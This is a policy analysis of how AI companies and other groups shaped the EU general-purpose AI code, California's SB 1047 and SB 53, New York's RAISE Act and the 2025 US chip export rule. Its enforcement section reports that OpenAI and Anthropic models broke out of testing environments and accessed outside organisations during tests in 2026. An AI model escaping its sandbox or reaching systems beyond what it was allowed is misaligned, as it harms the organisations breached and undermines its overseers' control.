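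This is better evidence of influence than anything in the consultation on the US AI Action Plan, because the companies requested a specific change and the next draft included it. It does not prove influence, because the companies had a legal argument that the chairs might have accepted from anyone. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a recruitment tool can discriminate unlawfully with a much weaker model. The counterargument is that the Act's definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights.

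The final chapter names four risks that every provider in this group must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination did not return to the named list. However, providers must search in a structured way for other systemic risks under five headings, including fundamental rights. Rights groups therefore recovered part of what they had lost in March, although providers still have considerable freedom to conclude that a particular risk to rights is not systemic.

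The route the two companies used matters as much as the result, because member states sit on the AI Board, which helps assess the code, and papers sent to national ministries do not appear in workshop minutes. BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, likewise sent its views on copyright to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI. The AI Office could regulate who spoke in its own meetings, but not whom companies met in the 27 member states' capitals.

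### Performance indicators and deadlines

Article 56 provides for key performance indicators, which would let the AI Office check whether a commitment is working. The second draft included them for each measure. Under the first draft, providers would review their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risk, every year. The second draft changed this to every six months.

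The final code dropped both provisions. It returned to a yearly review and contains no performance indicators. In its August 2025 assessment, the Commission accepted the lack of indicators because the code was new and the signatories differed in capacity, but it encouraged the signatories to develop them later. The safety section shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10.

These cuts are hard to attribute to one group. Twelve European digital trade associations complained after the third draft that its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. But CSIS, which supported a strong code, had also recommended streamlining the timelines and removing duplication. Some of the shortening may just be better drafting. The loss of the indicators is more serious, because without them the AI Office has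 to rely more on what providers say about themselves.

### Where the banks and insurers were

Banks and insurers could have joined, because the call was open to firms that build on others' models and to "other industry organisations". A bank or its trade association needed only to register and show an interest. They also had good reason to join, since cyber offence is one of the four risks the code names.

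The clearest contribution from the insurance side came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, which represents more than 30,000 actuaries through 38 national associations. It answered the public consultation in September 2024, using the questionnaire in the European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). It said that actuaries and insurers were unlikely to develop general-purpose models but might use them, and it wrote with those users in mind. It wanted providers to disclose the conditions in which a model tends to make errors, document how they manage risk as the model changes, and quantify the risks from abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow. It declined to comment on copyright because it had little expertise in the subject.

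These are sensible requests from a careful customer. An insurer that expected to pay thousands of simultaneous claims would have made others, for example about which incidents providers must report and whether anyone outside the AI Office would see the reports.

Some financial services companies were also represented indirectly through SIIA, a US software trade association with nearly 400 member companies, which responded to the same consultation. SIIA supported model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model, and warned that rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Because its members also work in software and education, it is unlikely to say much about payment systems.

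No bank or banking association appears in the main accounts of the drafting. CSIS identifies factions of groups worried about extreme risks, consumer and rights organisations, copyright holders, model providers, open-source developers, and firms that use models, which it describes as typically small or medium-sized. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions representatives of European corporations among the about 350 organisations without access to the provider workshops, but names no financial firm. A few financial bodies may well have attended, since nearly 400 organisations were admitted, but if so, they had no visible influence on the argument about cyber risk.

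One reason may be that the code places no duties on them. A bank's lawyers read the AI Act for its rules on credit scoring, which bind banks, and could easily treat a code for model developers as irrelevant to the bank.

### Were providers heard too little or too much?

Industry writers thought the process was biased against the companies it concerned. In an IAPP article, the lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess pointed out that providers made up around 4% of the participants. They argued that Article 56 gives providers a larger role than other participants. They also argued that providers know the technology best and that a code written without them might not work. In their view, too many of the chairs came from academia. In January 2025, Google privately told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

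The 4% figure is a poor measure of the providers' influence. It is a share of about 1,000 participants, most of whom worked for organisations that would never have to apply the code. The providers' share roughly doubles when counted by organisation, since a little over 30 companies were on the reported list for the provider workshops and the AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations. Industry of all kinds made up about 20% of participants. More importantly, the chairs alone decided what went into the text, so the number of participants mattered less than it would have in a vote. Thirty companies with a private workshop in every round had a better chance of persuading the chairs than several hundred people using emoji reactions.

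Padova and Thess have a stronger point about the wording of Article 56, which does distinguish those who participate from those who support. MediaLaws, arguing the opposite case, overstates the article by saying it calls for involving all interested parties. The text requires only that the code take account of their interests. But the provider workshops already put the distinction between participating and supporting into practice. The drafters also do not seem to have ignored industry, given how far the second draft narrowed outside evaluation and how much the third softened the copyright chapter. In that chapter, a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

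The opposite complaint came in June 2025 from Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that argues for strong AI rules. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had shown only them the latest version of the text. They believed that officials had come to measure success by whether large US companies signed, and that this let those companies dilute the code by threatening not to sign.

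Other accounts support much of this. According to MediaLaws, drafting paused after the third draft, and consultations with providers followed. Civil society groups had asked for their own workshop from the start but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest, who followed the process for the free-expression group Article 19, recalled officials telling them that "there would only be minor changes possible". US officials also pressed the Commission, and in April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent it a letter against the code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

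The text only partly supports the charge of dilution. The changes that rights groups and authors resented most, on discrimination and copyright, were already in the March draft, so late access cannot explain them. Between March and July the safety chapter became shorter, which suited the companies. But outside evaluation remained the default, although most of the industry opposed it, and the code gave fundamental rights a firmer place. If a few US companies did try to gut the safety chapter in those months, they largely failed. They may have won smaller changes, but these are impossible to trace because no other participant saw the versions in between. That secrecy is a good reason to object to the late meetings, even if they changed little.

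Both camps distrusted Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Microsoft had named Wavestone a partner of the year, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers, and the biggest technology companies were paying members of CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, thought that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Padova and Thess, from industry's side, had warned months earlier against letting consultants screen what stakeholders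 wrote. With 354 responses to digest in a few weeks, whoever writes the summaries has real influence, and publishing them would have taken little effort.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to prove compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means.

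Meta refused to sign the code, announcing its decision in February 2025. It had argued since the second draft that the code went beyond the Act and was "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the announcement came months before the final text, and they take this as a sign that the decision had little to do with the code's contents. Meta could reply that it objected to requirements that had been in the drafts from early on. Google had also cast doubt on its participation but then signed, so its reluctance was probably at least partly a bargaining position.

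Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still show by its own methods that it meets the same duties under the Act, and the Commission expects this to take more work. Nemitz and Oueslati warn that a US court might treat the code as a standard of reasonable care, so a company that ignored it could look negligent after an accident. They also expect such a standard to make the risks of general-purpose AI insurable, because an insurer can ask whether a customer meets it. No court has yet had to decide whether the code sets such a standard, but the possibility gives insurers an interest in the wording of a code they did little to shape.

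Signatories also have a continuing channel to the AI Office. According to the European Commission, they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs and which works on applying the code consistently. Much of the code needs interpretation, and in October 2026 the Commission published a whole report on one commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* advises companies on who should own, monitor, oversee and independently check each risk.

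Other groups now have their own standing body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, though its remit is broader. The forum met for the second time in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one from the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not get its full powers to investigate until a year later. In the meantime it planned to rely on "qualified alerts" from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models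 already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Office expected each company to have signed the code or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The regulator's first checks therefore included outside evaluation, which the industry had tried to limit.

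The AI Office also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A bank, for example, can now report problems with a supplier's model directly to the Office, which it could not easily do while the chairs were writing the code.

Two incidents from the summer have become the code's first serious test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies have signed the code, and both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By November the AI Office was also asking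 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

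The Commission faces a legal obstacle because the Act exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before release. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Whether the models were already on sale made no difference to the organisations they broke into. If the lawyers are right, the code offers outsiders little protection from a model that causes damage before release, and consultation on the code could not have changed that, because the exemption is in the Act.

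In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. With 36 evaluators and no performance indicators in the code, the AI Office is poorly placed to verify them alone.

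## The California and New York frontier AI laws

Opponents of a US state bill get several chances to change or block it. Committees can amend it, either chamber can reject it, and the governor can veto it or demand changes in return for a signature. Anyone may write to legislators or testify, but legislators do not have to respond, unlike federal agencies that propose a rule. California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and in both states the final law required much less of developers than the original bill.

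In California, a private group can sponsor a bill, which means that it proposes the bill or helps write it and then argues for it in the legislature. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They started from a stronger position than campaign groups in Brussels, which could only respond to other people's drafts.

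### SB 1047

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the June 2024 version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit auditors and receive incident reports.

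The committee's staff called these requirements "not onerous", since developers already claimed to do much the same. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also opposed it, telling Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's technological lead.

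In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) instead promised to back the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. Its main objection was that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred, based on standards that nobody yet knew how to write. As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and that the first product launch under that policy still uncovered many ambiguities.

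Under Anthropic's proposed replacement, developers would publish a safety plan but choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could in most cases act only against a developer that had no plan or lied about its plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom while the state faced a huge budget deficit. He denied that the changes made the bill weak. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's proposal. The company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

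The amendments did not satisfy other critics. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and might therefore give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a framework. The group took public feedback on a draft and published its final report in June 2025.

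The report strongly emphasized transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

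The objection in Newsom's veto message also applies to SB 53. Like the bill he vetoed, SB 53 covers only the largest models and ignores whether they operate in high-risk settings. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers, so the burden on them probably mattered more to the veto than the message suggests. The experts may also have changed Newsom's mind about regulating large models.

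The table compares the two versions of SB 1047 with the law that California enacted.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Required, with a duty of "reasonable care" | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it, but the state sets no standard for its content |
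| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor from 2028 | Mandatory, but developers need not adopt the recommendations | None |
| Liability and penalties | Damages for people harmed; penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, or 30% for later violations | The quality of the safety plan counts when a court assesses liability; fewer grounds to sue before harm | No new liability for harm; penalties of up to $1 million |
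| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency takes over some of its powers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

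Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety plan. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold must publish a simpler report on each model.

### Which changes came from whom

Three of the August 2024 amendments closely match requests in Anthropic's July letter. The company had asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, to narrow the state's power to sue before any harm, and to make the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to its liability. Legislators did all three, though they moved some of the division's powers to another agency. The liability clause is the strongest evidence of the letter's influence, because the idea was unusual and Anthropic had called it the core of its proposal. The letter may have had less to do with abolishing the division, because Wiener said he needed to save money and that change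 did so.

Legislators rejected several of Anthropic's other requests in 2024, but some of these reappeared a year later in SB 53. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, no whistleblower provisions for contractors, and no duty on cloud providers to check the identity of large customers. SB 53 matches all three requests. It also lets developers redact their published plans if they keep the unredacted information for five years, much as Anthropic had suggested. These matches suggest that the company's letter remained influential after the bill it concerned had failed, although other companies may have made the same requests.

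Not every dropped provision can be attributed to the letter. Anthropic wanted liability after a catastrophe, and SB 53 has no such provision. The company had also named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. It endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes it as the first large AI company to do so.

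Pressure from trade associations better explains the later cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee does not record which group asked for which cut.

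The timing also favoured organisations that could react fast. The main amendments are dated 5 September 2025, and the committee met on 11 September. Its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored it in the State Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it through a second bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

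This procedure gives a governor far more control over the text than a simple veto does. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bores and Hochul then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of the original bill's provisions. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

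The June text covered developers based on how much they spent on computing power. The amended act applies its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's law does. The amendments also lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

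The law's text is harder to trace to particular stakeholders in New York than in California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. That is plausible, but the governor and legislators did the decisive bargaining, and it left no document comparable to Anthropic's itemised letter. Even without lobbying, Hochul had a reason to copy California, because developers would find two similar laws easier to follow than two different ones.

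### Campaign money in Bores's race for Congress

Bores then ran for the US House of Representatives in Manhattan and promised to regulate AI at the federal level too. Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours lighter regulation, made him its top target. By mid-June 2026 it had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that such spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry.

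Other groups then spent even more to help Bores. A week before the vote, groups that Anthropic partly funded had spent over $10 million, according to Brown and colleagues. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives final totals of about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. City & State (2026) puts the supporting side's total at around $18 million.

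Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, but Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result is weak evidence of what AI money can achieve. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

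The money may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal. In his view, Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they regulate AI without the industry's input, while the groups that Anthropic funds want them to expect help. Kovacevich's association opposed both California bills, so he is not a neutral observer, but his account fits Bores's own warning. If he is right, some legislators would decide not to introduce bills, and that effect would be very hard to measure.

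The primary came too late to affect the RAISE Act, because Hochul had signed the final amendments three months earlier. The prospect of such spending could have affected the act sooner, since Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, while the act was waiting for Hochul's decision. There is no evidence that this changed her position.

### How companies influence policy without leaving a letter

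Letters and election filings show only part of what companies do. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn how companies might bring about regulatory capture.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were anonymous. Most of the experts worked in universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. The researchers did not contact current employees of general-purpose model developers. They showed each expert a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

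| Route of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
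| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Several experts thought that companies' voluntary safety policies had set the agenda for later regulation, which helps explain the California bills. SB 1047's safety protocols resembled policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted, as Anthropic pointed out in its July letter. Developers had therefore influenced the bill's central idea before anyone wrote to a legislator about it. Like Dickinson, one former congressional staffer suspected that large companies might want to hold competitors to their own practices.

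The experts also reported that companies pushed to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message that September. But many people outside industry also prefer to regulate uses, so the similarity is only weak evidence of industry influence.

Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, the danger Stigler emphasises in his theory. Only one mentioned information overload, the tactic central to Wagner's account of information capture. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

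The counts in the table indicate what experts noticed but do not measure how much each route changed policy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose their experts at random and that practices could change once regulation began. They also looked only for harmful influence by companies on US policy, so the study cannot show how often industry advice improves a rule. Giving the experts a ready-made table probably influenced their answers, although they could add routes of their own.

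The role of campaign money has changed quickly. In early 2024, interviewees in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important route of influence, though one expert pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's promise to fund candidates who shared its views. By late June 2026, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on that year's elections, according to figures Rogelberg cites. Nearly $28 million came from groups that favour safety rules and $22 million from groups that favour lighter regulation.

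Spending on lobbyists has been less evenly divided. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a darker view in a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Their categories include the framing of public debate and contentious readings of privacy, copyright and labour law. The total shows how much companies try to influence policy, but not how many of these attempts would meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard for capture.

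### Banks and insurers

Banks and insurers had no visible influence on the law in either state. The Assembly committee's staff list none among the main supporters and opponents of the two California bills. Some financial firms may have registered a position or been represented by the California Chamber of Commerce, but the chamber did not focus mainly on their risks. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the chamber thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

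A bank's security team would have had good reason to object to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. SB 53 raises the figure to $1 billion and covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to plan and direct an attack on a payment system, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside that part of the definition, even though it is one of the attacks banks have most reason to fear.

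Banks and insurers will also learn little from the reports developers must file. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated data once a year from 2027. This protects trade secrets and security details, but insurers cannot price risk from yearly totals, and banks cannot tell whether an incident involved a model they use.

Insurers also had a stake in the liability rules. A developer that might have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to check how the developer manages its risks. Anthropic's August letter mentioned insurance regulation and stronger liability as possible ways to make safety plans effective, but SB 53 contains neither.

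Financial firms may now find it easier to be heard in New York, because the amended RAISE Act gives broad powers to write and enforce rules to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Its officials know these firms and can ask them what a serious AI incident would do to a payment system. The department has also long inspected companies that are reluctant to disclose their weaknesses. Legislators gave it this role without any visible request from the financial industry.

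### Did industry make the laws workable or weaken them?

The first argument that industry made the laws workable is that SB 53 became law, whereas SB 1047 was vetoed and so protected nobody. Developers also had practical knowledge that legislators lacked. Anthropic noticed, for example, that one passage in SB 1047 might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It also argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. A law written without understanding developers' work could waste effort that would otherwise go into safety.

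SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes and prohibits it from misleading the public about that plan. The developer must also assess the risks of models it uses only internally and send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. California's rules on internal use may be broader than the EU's, which exempt research before release.

But the cuts removed much more than impractical details. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and it requires no independent check on a developer's claims. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Anthropic warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. It also wanted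 "harder incentives", few of which are in SB 53.

SB 53's narrower definition of an incident may matter most because it can exclude near misses. Regulators most need to hear about these, since they reveal a problem before anyone dies. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, but without deception or injury, a break-in like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 would probably not qualify.

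The loss of audits is also hard to defend on practical grounds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already accepted outside evaluation as the default when they signed the EU's code. California's audits would have checked compliance with the law, which is a somewhat different job, but they would not have begun until 2030, giving auditors more than four years to prepare.

Both readings are therefore partly right, but about different changes. Anthropic's 2024 proposals mostly made the bill more flexible while keeping a serious penalty for failure. The 2025 cuts removed much of what remained of that penalty, along with the outside checks. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a stricter bill. New York's experience suggests there was at least some room for one, since Hochul threatened the legislature with a veto but then accepted a 72-hour reporting deadline and a dedicated oversight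 office.

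## The 2025 US export rule on AI chips and model weights

The US Commerce Department issued a worldwide rule on AI chips and model weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It published no draft beforehand, unlike legislators in California and New York, who argued over public drafts for months. Four months after the rule was issued, and two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

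The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued the rule under the title Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI from one country to another.

### Chips, weights and data centres

The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but buyers in other countries could smuggle chips into China or rent them to Chinese companies over the internet. BIS therefore extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders.

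BIS also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to the law firm Steptoe, these were the first US export controls on model weights. They covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold. BIS did not control weaker models because copies were already stored around the world.

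Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | Generally no licence, once the buyer certifies how it will use the chips | Generally no licence, subject to conditions |
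| Most other countries | Licence required, with caps on volume; small orders exempt | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| China, Russia, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Strict licensing, as before | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |

A buyer in the middle group could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, which the White House said covered the "overwhelming majority" of orders. Larger buyers could apply for approved status and then build data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. An approved company from one of the 18 favoured countries could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A US company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Approved companies from the middle group faced a cap in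 each country, which BIS set about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

To be approved, applicants also had to meet US standards for cybersecurity and for transporting chips, report their installations twice a year and accept possible audits.

### A rule first and comments afterwards

BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has received any comments and which the agency may revise afterwards. BIS invited comments until 15 May 2025 and delayed most of the duties until the same day to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it before complying. Some security standards were to follow in January 2026. Because the comment period ended on the day most of the duties began, BIS could not have considered the last comments before then.

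An agency that skips prior comment must usually have good cause, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains as a finding that prior comment is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. BIS did not need such a finding because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the notice-and-comment procedure. The Act also exempts them from the usual right to challenge an agency's decision in court, so BIS had little reason to fear a lawsuit if it ignored a good comment.

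Officials told Export Compliance Daily that they acted at once partly because they estimated that US models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, so "every minute counts". They also expected buyers, including Chinese ones, to stockpile chips if they knew the rule was coming. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had bought enough chips for years of base stations before strict US controls applied to it.

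The stockpiling argument is sound in principle but applies only partly to this rule. The delayed compliance date gave many buyers in the middle group four months to order chips before the caps applied. A proposed rule would probably have given them longer, since the agency would have had to read comments and then write a final version. The change of president seems to explain the timing better. A new administration can drop a proposal without any formal step, but needs another rule to remove one already in force.

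### Who saw the rule before publication

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to write the rule and had taken account of private-sector views each time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers. But John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that officials had rushed the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry", according to MeriTalk.

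Both accounts could be true, because a company can meet officials many times without seeing the text or changing it. Oracle, which rents out computing power, knew about the framework in advance. On 19 December 2024, Oracle executive Ken Glueck (2024) attacked it by name in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* and predicted that it would hand most of the world's advanced AI business to China. He published a second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), on 5 January, and Breaking Defense (2025) inferred from its details that he had read a nearly final draft. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in the same post he accused the government of acting "surreptitiously" and "without industry consultation".

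Oracle's posts also weaken the case for secrecy, because anyone who wanted to stockpile chips could have learned of the plan from the company's blog more than three weeks before the rule appeared.

The government's claim to have listened is hard to check because officials did not say which companies they met or what they changed as a result. Raimondo pointed out that the rule exempted supply-chain shipments, so manufacturers could still send chips abroad for packaging. This exemption may have come from those talks, since a chipmaker would have asked for it, but officials could also have thought of it themselves.

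### Which complaints consultation could have answered

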